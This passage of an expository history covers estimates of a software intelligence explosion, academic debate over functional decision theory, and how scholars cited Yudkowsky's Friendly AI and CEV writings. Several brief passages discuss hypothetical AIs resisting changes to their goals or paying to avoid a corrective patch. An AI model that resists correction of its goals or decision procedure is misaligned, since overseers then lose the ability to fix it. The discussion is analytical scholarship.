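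They even describe a case in which superintelligent AI stops growth. If an invention needs a final step that only humans can do, and AI makes each invention obsolete almost immediately, nobody will bother to do the human step. They note that this result disappears if AI can do that step too.

According to the survey *Economic growth under transformative AI*, most models of a "singularity" before this work were not meant to show how AI or any other specific technology would fit into standard economics. Yudkowsky pointed out a related gap in 2013, quoting Anders Sandberg, who had reviewed those models and noted a "notable lack" of any that explained an intelligence explosion.

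More recent economists cite him more directly. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, who study what happens when AI automates AI research, cite both Good and Yudkowsky's 2013 report for the argument that self-improvement leads to an intelligence explosion and rapid economic growth. They also note that OpenAI has set March 2028 as its target for developing AI that can do such research.

### Estimates of the returns

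Much of the recent work tries to estimate λ divided by β, which is roughly the number of times software doubles in quality when the total research effort behind it doubles. If AIs do all the research and nothing else limits it, progress accelerates when this ratio is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1.

In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and Houlden (2025) used a central guess of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which includes both acceleration and fizzle. They put the chance that automated research would compress more than three years of AI progress into one at about 60%, and the chance of more than ten years at about 20%. Yudkowsky wanted probabilities of this kind from his third step, but these ones depend on Davidson and Houlden's judgment about several inputs that nobody has measured well.

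Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI progress, returned to chess in *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024). The paper examined the open-source program Stockfish, whose developers keep unusually good records of their tests, and found a ratio somewhat below 1. So chess, which Yudkowsky used to show how far software can outpace hardware, may fall just short of a self-sustaining explosion. But chess is a narrow problem, and its returns needn't match those of AI research in general.

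The need for chips is even harder to estimate. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024 and asked whether clever researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. They can in the paper's basic model, but not in a second model that accounts for the rising expense of experiments on the largest systems. Both models rest on reasonable assumptions, so the data don't settle whether a lack of computing power would prevent an explosion.

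METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures their progress by how long skilled people take to do the tasks that the models can complete. This shows how quickly AI is improving, but it can't by itself show the returns on improving intelligence, because companies have been adding researchers, money and chips at the same time. Researchers' own impressions of how much AI helps them may also be wrong. In a METR experiment in early 2025, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, yet believed that the tools had made them about 20% faster. AI tools have improved a lot since then, but a company that wants to know how much AI is speeding up its research still has to measure it.

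All these estimates of the returns come from years when humans did most of the research. Yudkowsky himself objected to Hanson that a ratio measured with human researchers may not hold once AIs replace them, and that objection applies to these estimates too. AIs might share what they learn so well that λ rises, as Yudkowsky expected, or they might all have the same ideas and duplicate one another's work, which would lower λ.

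## The decision theory before academic referees, 2014 to 2026

The 2013 report left the mathematics to economists, but the institute's own researchers did most of the work of turning Yudkowsky's 2010 report on decision theory into academic papers. A conference accepted one of these papers, a philosophy journal rejected another, and one of the most respected philosophy journals published a third.

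### Robbing an AI

The first of them began as the institute's technical report 2014–7, *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), which tried to define the best available decision formally. Soares and Fallenstein thought people who can't say what a good decision is in theory probably aren't ready to program a machine to approximate one. They started by showing how somebody could rob an AI that follows either of the standard theories.

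In one story, an AI has grown rich on the stock market. It thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal at a company it has invested in, which would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the AI perfectly finds out whether the scandal is real. The researcher then asks for $100 million, but only if there is no scandal and the AI will pay, or there is a scandal and the AI will refuse. The message explains all this. An AI that uses EDT pays, because refusing would be terrible news about the scandal. The average losses are:

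- An AI that pays: 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million
- An AI that refuses: 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million

An AI that uses CDT refuses, since paying can't prevent a scandal. But the researcher can extort money from it with a computer virus, which will cost each of them at least $150 million unless the AI pays $100 million within a day. The researcher will release the virus only if confident that the AI will pay. Once the virus is out, paying is cheaper than refusing, so the AI pays. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus.

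Yudkowsky's 2010 argument that a CDT agent would rewrite itself didn't cover predictions based on its old code. Soares and Fallenstein showed that this gap leaves the agent open to blackmail. Suppose a researcher steals an AI's original code and plans to threaten it with a virus. The AI then gets a chance to install a patch that would make it refuse all such demands. It reasons that the patch can't change what the researcher predicts from the stolen code. If the researcher releases the virus anyway, the AI will lose $150 million by refusing instead of $100 million by paying. An AI that expected this might pay $49 million to avoid the patch. Programmers therefore can't count on a clever AI to repair its own decision theory, which gives them a more practical reason to care about these puzzles than Newcomb's problem does.

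### Supposing the impossible

Soares and Fallenstein's remedy combines Dai's idea of choosing a whole policy in advance with Yudkowsky's idea of choosing an algorithm's output. They couldn't complete it because, like Yudkowsky in 2010, they had no formal account of what would follow if the output were different. Philosophers call a supposition that breaks the laws of logic a *counterpossible*. People seem able to reason about some counterpossibles. For example, a computer scientist can describe how internet security would collapse if every problem with an easily checked answer were also easy to solve, and the description would still make sense even if someone proved otherwise.

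One way to give a program this ability is to add a node for its algorithm to a causal diagram, as Yudkowsky had done, but somebody has to draw the diagram. It is unclear how the program would recognise its own algorithm in an opponent written in another programming language, or what it should conclude about an opponent that only resembles it.

The other approach they describe needs no diagram. The program goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, and for each one it looks for a mathematical proof that some choice leads to it. It makes the first choice for which it finds a proof. For example, in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, exploiting the other player might be worth 3, mutual cooperation 2 and mutual defection 1. The program can't prove that either choice gets it 3, but it can prove that cooperating gets it 2, so it cooperates.

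This method can fail on an easy case when it is applied to a simpler agent, which makes it hard to trust as a definition of the best choice. Suppose that High, Medium and Low yield 3, 2 and 1, and that the agent is a machine that always picks Low. One can prove that the machine doesn't pick Medium. Because anything follows from a contradiction, one can also prove that if it picks Medium, it gets 3. If the method considers Medium before High, it will recommend Medium instead of High. The method avoids this error when it is applied to its own choice, because a proof that it would never pick Medium would make it pick Medium, which is a contradiction.

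A program that predicts well can also lose to someone who doesn't. Suppose two players each write down a number from 0 to 10, and each receives their own number in dollars if the total is 10 or less. A human who has heard that the program predicts extremely well writes 9. The program predicts this and writes 1.

A 2015 conference on artificial general intelligence accepted a shorter and more modest version, retitled *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*. Soares and Fallenstein dropped the blackmail stories and the opening argument about superintelligent machines. They kept the two incomplete formalisations and wrote that they knew of no formal method for evaluating counterpossibles that would suit decision theory.

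### From timeless to functional

Yudkowsky and Soares gave the theory its present name in 2017. Under *functional decision theory* (FDT), an agent asks which output of its decision function would have the best results. When two systems compute the same function, Yudkowsky and Soares say that their behaviour "subjunctively depends" on that function. The rule looks much like the one for TDT:

- FDT: choose the act *a* with the highest total of U(*o*) × P(*o* | do(FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a*))

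Here *o* is a possible outcome, *P* is the agent's set of probabilities, *G* is its diagram of what depends on what, and *x* is everything it has observed.

The main change is that an FDT agent uses her observation *x* only to pick out the relevant question, which is what her function should return when she sees *x*. A TDT agent instead takes its observations as given. Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent and you can see a million dollars in box B. CDT and EDT both recommend taking the extra $1,000. An FDT agent leaves it, because the predictor fills box B only for people it expects to leave the $1,000 when they see a full box. People like her therefore usually find it full. This moves the theory towards Dai's, and in a footnote Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer a version that chooses whole policies.

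They also explain how an agent can have a diagram that includes a node for its own calculation on that very diagram. This sounds circular, but a theorem that Stephen Kleene published in 1938 shows how to construct such a thing. (They made at least one slip elsewhere, valuing one box at $999,000 for an EDT agent and $990,000 for an FDT agent. It should be $990,000 for both.)

However, somebody still has to supply the agent with the arrows. Yudkowsky and Soares call working them out from evidence "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of FDT. They regard the difficulty as technical, since mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false. But the FDT agent in their example is almost certain that she will take one box, so when she asks what would happen if her function returned "both", she is supposing something she already believes to be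 false. The comparison with an open conjecture therefore doesn't help much.

### Cheating death

Soares also worked with Ben Levinstein, an academic philosopher, on *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2017), which they presented at a workshop. Newcomb's problem had divided philosophers for decades, so Soares and Levinstein tried to persuade them differently, by looking for cases where they thought CDT was obviously wrong.

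"Cheating Death in Damascus" adapts its main dilemma from Gibbard and Harper. You are in Damascus, and Death tells you that he is coming for you tomorrow. You can stay, or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo, and you value your life at $1,000. Death, who predicts you perfectly, decided yesterday which city to visit and can't change his mind. If you and Death are in the same city tomorrow, you die.

CDT has trouble giving stable advice. If you are 90% sure that you'll stay, you should be 90% sure that Death will be in Damascus. The two options are then worth:

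- Stay: 0.1 × $1,000 = $100
- Flee: 0.9 × $1,000 − $1 = $899

Fleeing looks much better. But as you lean towards it, you become more confident that Death is in Aleppo, and staying starts to look better again. The philosopher James Joyce says that you should keep adjusting until the options are equally good, which happens when you are 50.05% sure of staying, and that you may then choose either. A CDT agent may therefore pay a dollar to die in Aleppo. An FDT agent stays, since Death will find her anyway, and saves the dollar.

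Arif Ahmed, another philosopher, added a coin to the story. Fleeing is now free, but for $1 you can buy a coin whose landing even Death can't predict, and use it to choose your city. This gives you a 50% chance of surviving, so buying the coin is worth $499. A CDT agent won't buy it. If she thinks Death is in Damascus with probability *q*, staying is worth $1,000(1 − *q*) and fleeing is worth $1,000*q*, and one of these is always at least $500. She therefore chooses a city without the coin, and dies because Death can predict her choice.

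The decision theorist Wolfgang Schwarz discusses Ahmed's case in *Dicing with death*. He notes that someone who is completely undecided already gives herself a 50% chance of surviving in either city, which is why the coin has no benefit according to CDT. But she also knows that Death always finds people who choose for themselves, so it's strange for her to rely on that 50%.

Some unusual version of CDT might recommend the coin. Soares and Levinstein therefore added a third destination, which every standard version rules out. You can pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. If you die there, you get to talk to the gods, which you value at $1,501. The payoffs are:

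| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| You go to Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| You stay in Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| You climb Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

You would do better in Damascus than on Olympus wherever Death is, so CDT rules out climbing Olympus. A CDT agent goes to one of the cities and gets nothing. An FDT agent knows that Death will be wherever she goes, so she compares 0 for each city with 500 for Olympus and starts climbing.

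An EDT agent climbs too, so to show that FDT differs from EDT, Soares and Levinstein reuse the scandal story with a termite infestation in place of the scandal. An EDT agent pays the blackmailer, whereas an FDT agent refuses because paying has no effect on the infestation.

They also defend FDT against a case of Joyce's that resembles the chewing-gum puzzle. You are deciding whether to shoot a tyrant. A fifth of the population have a brain lesion that makes them bolder but gives them shaky hands. 80% of them shoot and always miss, which is worth −30. Of everyone else, only 10% shoot, but they always hit, which is worth 10. Two-thirds of shooters therefore have the lesion, and the average result for all shooters is about −17, compared with 0 for not shooting.

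FDT nevertheless seems to recommend shooting. A lesion can't change the output of a mathematical function, and if your choice is no evidence about your brain, shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2. Soares and Levinstein reply that the lesion must sometimes bypass the theory and make people shoot regardless of what FDT recommends. In the version they work out, those people bring down the average, and people who act on FDT's advice gain 2. This reply is consistent, but it relies on a mechanism that Joyce didn't describe, much as Yudkowsky's treatment of the gum relied on an added mechanism.

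### Schwarz's referee report

Yudkowsky and Soares sent *Functional Decision Theory* to a philosophy journal, which asked Schwarz to referee it. He recommended that they revise it heavily and resubmit. They had already revised it once, so the editors rejected it. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz published his main complaints but said the paper made "a significant point".

He thought that Yudkowsky and Soares kept switching between asking what would happen if you took only box B and asking what would happen if FDT recommended taking only box B. When box B is already empty, the natural answer to the first question is that you would get nothing. He advised them to drop their claims about what would happen if you acted differently and to discuss only what FDT recommends.

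Schwarz's most damaging objections are about counterpossibles. When mathematicians suppose that there is a largest prime, they derive a contradiction. An FDT agent who reasoned the same way could conclude that box B would contain a million dollars, or nothing, or a round square. Soares and Fallenstein had run into the same problem in 2014. Schwarz added that an agent who supposes a mathematical falsehood while remaining certain of basic arithmetic no longer has consistent probabilities. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a theorem of Joyce's, which derives expected utility from simpler conditions on preferences and beliefs, also applies to FDT. But the theorem assumes consistent probabilities, so their claim needed an argument they hadn't given, a gap that general readers would usually miss.

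Schwarz also doubted that FDT agents "win". Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in every "fair" problem. This is a looser version of Yudkowsky's category of decision-determined problems, since the outcome may also depend on what the agent would have done in other circumstances. A supporter of CDT can answer that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the box. Schwarz saw no neutral definition of fairness on which FDT always does best.

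Schwarz thought the paper made too little use of earlier literature. It didn't mention Justin Fisher's "disposition-based decision theory" or David Gauthier's book *Morals by Agreement*, both of which respond to similar cases. The public preprint does cite a later article by Gauthier, but only in a sentence that names six precursors without comparing any of them to FDT. Schwarz also said that Yudkowsky and Soares misdescribed CDT and ignored almost all detailed formulations of it.

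His own suggestion for building agents that cooperate was to change what they care about. In his prisoner's dilemma, two clones each get one year in prison if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten. A CDT agent who cares about her clone's sentence as much as her own adds the two together. If her clone stays silent, the total is 2 years if she stays silent too and 10 if she confesses. If her clone confesses, the total is 10 either way. She therefore has no reason to confess. A CDT agent with enough pride would likewise refuse to pay a blackmailer.

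Schwarz's solution would probably work for many human dealings. He accepted that his agent would still take both of Newcomb's boxes, but said such situations practically never arise. They might arise for an AI whose code somebody has stolen. One commenter also objected that his solution blurs the line between an agent's goals and its strategy for reaching them.

The exchange didn't bring the two sides much closer. In the LessWrong discussion *On Functional Decision Theory (Wolfgang Schwarz)*, one reader declined to answer on Schwarz's blog because of "his confusion about the theory". Schwarz later told a commenter that the "hubris" of FDT's defenders was another reason academics hadn't taken it up.

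### Can a good theory recommend a sure loss?

Schwarz imagines that a blackmailer knows a secret that would ruin you and wants only $1 to keep quiet. He says you should obviously pay, but under FDT you should refuse, because blackmailers tend not to target people who refuse. He thinks this is irrelevant once someone is blackmailing you.

A commenter replied that FDT's recommendation depends on how often the blackmailer mistakenly targets people who would refuse to pay. Suppose ruin would cost you $100,000, and the blackmailer always targets people who would pay. If he also targets 1% of people who would refuse, refusing costs an average of $1,000 and paying costs $1, so FDT recommends paying. It recommends refusing only if he makes this mistake less than once in 100,000 times. Schwarz agreed that the details matter, but he needed only one possible case, such as one with a sufficiently reliable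 blackmailer.

Will MacAskill, a philosopher at Oxford, made the objection harder to avoid when he posted *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* on LessWrong in 2019. Carl Shulman had suggested the post as a quick way to understand why academics and people at the institute disagreed. MacAskill warned that it was sloppier than a philosophy paper and asked readers to take it as a sign of respect.

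In MacAskill's example, you must take one of two open boxes. You can see a bomb in the left box, and it will burn you to death if you take that box. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. Long ago a predictor simulated you, and put the bomb in the left box only if she expected you to take the right one. She makes a mistake once in a trillion trillion predictions. She has left a note saying that she expected you to take the right box. Nobody will ever predict your choices again. MacAskill thinks you should pay the $100, but under FDT you should take the left box, even though you will burn to death.

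FDT gives this verdict because it compares policies. People who would take the left box even if they saw a bomb almost never see one, so they keep their $100. Going left is the better policy unless you value your life at more than $100 trillion trillion. But you already know that you are in the rare case where going left kills you. MacAskill proposes that when an agent knows exactly what each option will lead to, any plausible theory should recommend the best one.

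Defenders of FDT answered that this principle would prevent some profitable bets. Suppose a good predictor offers to pay you $2 if you call a coin correctly, and asks for $1 if you don't. He pays only if he expects you would pay when you lose. The bet is worth 50 cents on average. But once you have lost, you know for certain that walking away is $1 better than paying. If you follow MacAskill's principle, you walk away, the predictor expects this, and you never win anything. This reply shows that the principle has a drawback, but losing a dollar on a bet you wanted to make is much easier to accept than burning to death.

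Soares had given a more general defence in 2017, when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published his answers to an anonymous correspondent. He argued that "all decision-making power comes from the ability to induce contradictions". On this view, a program that picks the best option makes it logically impossible for itself to pick a worse one. Likewise, an agent who would never pay blackmailers makes it impossible for a perfect predictor to blackmail her in the hope of payment. In MacAskill's story, however, the predictor sometimes fails, so the fatal case is extremely rare but possible, and the argument again depends on average outcomes.

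Schwarz also described a case in which he thought FDT did badly even on average. You know that having children would make you miserable, but you have reason to think that your father faced the same choice and used FDT. If FDT recommended childlessness, you probably wouldn't exist, and you would rather exist and be miserable. So FDT tells you to have children. CDT agents don't have children, and they live better lives. One commenter objected that the comparison is unfair because the CDT agent's existence never depended on the theory. Another said that your father's choice couldn't have been the same as yours, since his existence didn't depend on it in the same way. Schwarz replied that he had supposed only that you had reason to *believe* it was the same, and asked for a proper calculation. Nobody could do a definitive calculation without a rule for drawing the arrows.

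People have continued the argument on forums and blogs. *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, a critic's reply in a long exchange, first asks whether the rational act can differ from what the best kind of agent would do. If it can, FDT may be good advice for someone designing an agent but bad advice for someone looking at a bomb. *A Trilemma Regarding Newcomblike Problems*, written by a defender, treats the dispute as one about how to imagine the world in which you act differently. CDT holds the whole past fixed up to the moment of your act, while a defender of FDT has to say which parts of it should change.

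### Which systems run the same computation?

Under FDT, an agent treats the outputs of other instances of her computation as varying with her own, so the theory needs a way to determine what counts as another instance. MacAskill argued that there may be no fact about this. He imagined a foreign calculator that works like an ordinary one, except that it shows a minus sign wherever ours doesn't and omits it wherever ours shows one. It might be calculating the negative of each answer, or people in that country might use the sign to mark positive numbers, in which case it does the same calculation as ours. Nothing inside the machine determines which description is right, yet what FDT recommends could depend on it.

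Yudkowsky and Soares say they are agnostic about what computations ultimately are. This is a problem because most of the predictors the theory must handle aren't exact copies of the agent. In the 2017 workshop paper, Soares and Levinstein said that Death runs "a copy or near copy" of your decision procedure. They dropped this requirement in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, the anonymised manuscript for the journal. There, Death might just have an appointment book that lists where you will be, and if the book is reliable, what it lists still depends on your algorithm.

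They also added a limit. If 99% of blue-eyed people take both of Newcomb's boxes and the predictor looks only at eye colour, a blue-eyed FDT agent will take both boxes too, because the prediction doesn't depend on how she decides. This is sensible, but it means that applying FDT requires knowing how the predictor makes its predictions as well as how accurate they are. The manuscript has no general test for the cases between an appointment book and eye colour.

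### What review changed

These changes to the account of prediction are the clearest sign that the argument itself improved between the workshop and the journal. A referee may well have asked for them, but neither text records who did. The manuscript also adds a calculation for the termite case. The calculation includes a $1,000 loss for the agent even when the blackmailer sends no letter, which slightly overstates the cost of paying but doesn't affect the conclusion.

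The presentation changed more. Yudkowsky opened the 2010 report with Newcomb's problem. In *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020), Levinstein and Soares introduce it only after the Damascus cases, and say it can't settle the matter because intuitions about it are so divided. They state CDT in the terms its defenders use, discuss Joyce's latest version of it, and don't appeal to AI. They had written in the workshop paper and the manuscript that CDT and EDT face "fatal counterexamples", but the abstract published in *The Journal of Philosophy* has only "counterexamples".

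The institute took some satisfaction in the result. MIRI's *New paper* (2017) had said that FDT outperformed all earlier theories in every case the workshop paper considered. MIRI's *November 2019 Newsletter* (2019) reported the journal's acceptance and said that a poll had once ranked the journal second in philosophy for quality. Acceptance by such a journal shows that specialists found the argument worth discussing, which the institute couldn't show by self-publishing the 2010 report.

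The 2010 report gained less from this. Soares and his co-authors cite it in the 2014 report, the conference paper, the FDT preprint and the workshop paper, but citations by the institute's own researchers are weak evidence of its influence on anyone else. In the 2014 report, Soares and Fallenstein credit Yudkowsky and the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn with independently having the idea of choosing an algorithm's output, but in the conference version they credit Yudkowsky and Dai. When Schwarz later listed FDT alongside work by Fisher, Spohn and others, he cited the 2017 preprint, not the 2010 report.

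Peer review didn't solve the problem of counterpossibles. Levinstein and Soares admit in the manuscript that FDT needs a theory of counterpossibles and a theory of when two algorithms are similar, and that nobody has either. They could leave both for later because the dependencies in the cases they chose are fairly clear. Anyone programming an FDT agent from their paper would still have to draw the agent's diagram by hand.

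## Who cited the Friendly AI reports, and how scholars judged unrefereed work

Neither of Yudkowsky's reports on Friendly AI appeared in a philosophy journal, though his decision theory eventually did, with other people's help. Academics who wanted to discuss the reports therefore had to cite a file on the institute's website or rely on somebody else's summary.

### What the counts miss

PhilArchive, an online archive and index of philosophy papers, listed 21 citations of Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* on 27 January 2025. That total is fairly high for an essay without a bibliography, but low for an idea that people had been arguing about for two decades. The index dates the essay to 2001 instead of 2004, as does a reference list on PhilArchive that also includes works by Kant and Derek Parfit.

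An author's total citation count is less useful. SciSpace, a search engine for research papers, lists 759 citations for eight papers by Yudkowsky but doesn't show how many, if any, are to *Creating Friendly AI*. His two chapters in *Global Catastrophic Risks* probably account for a large share. In its overview of AI risk, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute cited Yudkowsky's work from 2008, not the 2001 report, for the term "Friendly AI".

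A philosophy index also misses most of the discussion on forums. On the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, people tagged at least seven posts with the label for Yudkowsky's idea in about five months up to early 2025. One was by Thomas Cederborg, who had found the negotiation scheme's flaw, which Yudkowsky conceded in 2023. Someone who read only journals might never hear of that flaw.

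Finally, a citation count gives a passing mention the same weight as a major influence. A commenter on *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals* had just read a philosophy dissertation from Rutgers University about how to act when you are unsure what is right. Its introduction named three inspirations, John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* and *Creating Friendly AI*, and discussed the last at the greatest length. According to the commenter, the dissertation explored strategies that help you achieve a wide range of goals, especially those you would have under better conditions. The report probably appealed to the dissertation's author because Yudkowsky's AI was also supposed to be unsure about its goals.

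The commenter didn't name the author, who was probably Andrew Sepielli. He deposited a Rutgers dissertation on moral uncertainty in December 2009. In his abstract, Sepielli asks whether you should do what is most probably right or what has the highest expected value. Suppose you are 80% sure that an act is slightly good (worth 1) and 20% sure that it is terrible (worth −10). The act is probably right, but its expected value is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−10) = −1.2, so Sepielli would advise against it. The abstract doesn't mention all-purpose strategies.

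### The institute's own restatements

People at or close to the institute did much of the early work of explaining Friendly AI to academics. Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009) wrote *Machine ethics and superintelligence* for researchers in machine ethics, who mostly imagined robots somewhat more capable than existing ones but less capable than people, and expected engineers to improve them gradually, within human society. Shulman and his co-authors pointed out that these assumptions make it much easier to design a well-behaved machine, and that they may not hold once machines are as capable as people.

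Some machine ethicists had suggested building robots that follow utilitarianism or a similar theory. In a companion paper, *Which consequentialism?* (Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton, 2009), the same three writers showed how many choices this leaves open. A familiar one is whether to maximise total or average happiness. Philosophers have long disagreed about such questions, but a programmer would have to settle them.

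Nick Tarleton restated CEV for the same audience in 2010, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition: A Meta-Level Approach to Machine Ethics*. He presented it as Yudkowsky's answer to a question machine ethicists were already asking, which was what goals to give a machine. People would build a system to discover what goals they would want machines to have if they thought about it carefully, instead of choosing a moral theory and programming it in. Tarleton compared this with other proposals and described the parts that still needed work.

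Tarleton's report was also unrefereed, though it looks academic. Its abstract cites two leading machine ethicists, Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, as "Wallach & Collin", an error that a referee from the field would have noticed.

The idea then appeared in a refereed book chapter, Muehlhauser and Helm's "Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics" (2012), which was titled "The Singularity and Machine Ethics" in an earlier draft. They don't mention CEV until late in the argument. They start by replacing the word "superintelligence" with "machine superoptimizer", a system that is extremely good at achieving its goals, whatever those are, because people tend to assume that an intelligent being is also honest or modest.

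They ask the reader to imagine a "Golem Genie" that will return in fifty years, demand a consistent set of moral principles and enforce them throughout the universe. It is immensely powerful and takes everything literally:

- If you tell it to maximise pleasure, it fills the universe with copies of the smallest mind that can feel pleasure.
- If you tell it to minimise human suffering, it painlessly kills everyone.
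- If you tell it to satisfy people's desires, it rewires their brains so that they are satisfied lying on the ground.

Muehlhauser and Helm turn Yudkowsky's mannequin objection to Hibbard into a general test for moral theories, though they admit that they can't run every theory through it. They support their conclusion with evidence that people don't know their own values very well. In one experiment, researchers showed men photographs of two women's faces and asked which they found more attractive. The researchers then asked the men to explain their choice, but sometimes handed them the wrong photograph. Few of the men noticed, and the rest gave reasons for preferring a face they had rejected. If people are this unreliable about their own preferences, a programmer can't just ask them to list their values.

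Muehlhauser and Helm introduced CEV only after this, as one of the "ideal preference" theories that philosophers had been discussing for decades. For these theories they cited, among others, the paper by Sobel that Yudkowsky had given up reading. Muehlhauser had proposed roughly this translation in 2011, and it made the idea much easier for philosophers to criticise. He and Helm wrote that one condition, that people "had grown up farther together", seemed especially vulnerable. They also asked how anyone would choose between methods of extrapolation, and whether a computer could finish the calculation without doing "unacceptable harm".

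Their most concrete suggestion came from neuroscience. The brain seems to have several systems for valuing things, including one that repeats whatever worked before and another that considers consequences. People's choices may be inconsistent because these systems compete, even if the second is fairly consistent on its own. If so, researchers might be able to find a person's underlying preferences in the second system. This is speculative, but it gives scientists something to test, which the 2004 essay doesn't.

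Some weak arguments remained after review. To show that extrapolated wishes might converge, Muehlhauser and Helm imagine that Johnny, who wants to worship Jesus, and Abir, who wants to worship Allah, both learn that neither exists. This assumes that both religions are false, so a believer has no reason to accept it. They also quote a popular story about an army neural network that was supposed to recognise tanks in a forest but had learned to distinguish sunny days from cloudy ones. Nobody seems to have traced the story to a documented experiment.

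Muehlhauser and Helm quote the 2004 essay on CEV rather than Tarleton's version. They cite *Creating Friendly AI* only for the remark that giving an AI human goals "faces many difficulties". Philosophers were still citing the original CEV essay in 2020 and 2022, long after both restatements were available, probably in part because its definition is short and easy to quote. For Friendly AI in general, the 2008 chapter was a more convenient source than *Creating Friendly AI*, a very long report whose author no longer agreed with it.

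Yudkowsky also tried the academic style. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, his chapter with Bostrom for the Cambridge handbook, begins with a bank whose software approves fewer and fewer black mortgage applicants although nobody has told it their race. It then turns to Deep Blue, whose programmers couldn't predict its moves but could trust that they would tend to win. Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that nobody could foresee everything a general AI might do either, so its designers would have to specify good behaviour by its consequences, such as not harming humans. Yudkowsky had defined Friendly AI in similar terms in 2001, but the chapter reaches the idea through problems that readers would already recognise.

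### Sympathetic philosophers

In 2010 David Chalmers published a long article about the intelligence explosion. *David Chalmers' "The Singularity"*, a summary posted on LessWrong, cites Yudkowsky's 2004 essay for one way of making AI safe, which is to program friendly values into it directly. Citing the essay for a possible approach doesn't commit Chalmers to CEV.

Chalmers also warned against an AI that "ensures that our values are fulfilled by changing our values", in a passage that Muehlhauser and Helm quote. Yudkowsky had explained the same danger to Michael Roy Ames on SL4 in 2004 but left it out of the essay. A philosopher would have been much more likely to come across it in Chalmers's article than on SL4.

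Nick Bostrom discussed CEV at much greater length in *Superintelligence* (Oxford University Press, 2014). He quotes the definition, explains the reasons for it and compares it with two alternatives. In the first, the AI does whatever is morally right. But if morality required as much pleasure as possible, the AI might replace humanity with beings that could generate pleasure more efficiently. In the second, the AI rules out everything that is morally wrong and lets humanity's extrapolated volition choose among the remaining options. This would address Yudkowsky's 2004 worry about a selfish majority, since the AI would disregard a vote to permit torture, provided that there are moral truths and the AI can discover them.

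Goertzel (2010), in *Coherent aggregated volition*, kept the idea of combining everyone's values from coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) but dropped the extrapolation. His AI would start with what people currently want and believe, and search for a set of goals that was logically consistent and simple to state. He thought someone could build a prototype, which is an advantage over CEV. But an AI that relies on people's present beliefs may act on their mistakes, for example by giving someone the box he asks for when he doesn't know it is empty.

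### Outsiders

Writers with weaker ties to the institute, or none, have mostly used CEV as an example to argue with. Four of the papers in PhilArchive's count show the range of subjects: what values AI should have, how to combine people's moral views, suffering in digital minds, and whether an AI could choose its own goals.

In the paper on combining moral views, Seth Baum argued that programmers have to decide whose views to include, how to find out what those views are and how to combine them before the AI starts, rather than leaving these hard questions to it, and that a bad decision could be catastrophic. Baum works outside Yudkowsky's institute but shares its concerns, as he runs an institute that studies catastrophic risks. Readers of Arbital made similar points about whose minds to include. Baum connected these points to social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's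 preferences into one decision, which already has a large refereed literature.

Wolfhart Totschnig, who wrote the paper on AIs that choose their own goals, challenged the assumption behind the institute's example of the car-painting AI, that an AI will resist any change to its final goal. He thought this relied on a questionable picture of goals, and argued that an AI might revise even its final goal as it came to understand the world better. Goertzel had a similar worry when he read the early drafts of *Creating Friendly AI*. This argument about stability threatens CEV more than complaints about its vagueness do.

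PhilArchive also lists a 2023 journal article by Adrià Moret. He objects that proposals such as CEV consider only what humans want, although a superintelligence would also affect animals and perhaps digital minds. He proposes "Sentientist Coherent Extrapolated Volition", which would take these beings into account too. The protection of animals would then not depend on humans' extrapolated wishes, as it did in Yudkowsky's proposal.

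CEV has changed a good deal as it has spread. The full title of *Analysis of the implications of the Moral Machine project*, another journal article, describes that project as an implementation of CEV. The Moral Machine was a website that asked millions of people whom a self-driving car should hit if it couldn't avoid a crash. Yudkowsky would have called their answers decisions rather than volitions.

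### Karnofsky changes his mind

In 2012 Karnofsky counted the shortage of impressive endorsements against the institute. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) said he had changed his view on this. By then he was running the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation that had grown out of GiveWell. Open Philanthropy's longer *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* sets out his reasoning.

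He had assumed that there were recognised experts on the subject, and that they ignored the institute because they had strong objections they hadn't bothered to write down. He had guessed that their main objection would be his own distinction between tools and agents.

Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on AI. He gradually concluded that most of their colleagues weren't interested in the institute's questions, or were afraid of looking unserious, and had no concrete reason for dismissing the risks. He expected AI researchers to ignore or attack Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, but it attracted a lot of favourable attention, and the well-known AI researcher Stuart Russell agreed that there was a problem in giving machines the right values. Karnofsky didn't find the published criticisms convincing, and he saw no AI researcher use his argument about tools.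 A conference in early 2015 finally persuaded him that the hidden objections didn't exist.

He decided that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought more about the subject than Bostrom and the institute's staff. From then on, he would be slower to treat a lack of expert endorsement as evidence against an argument.

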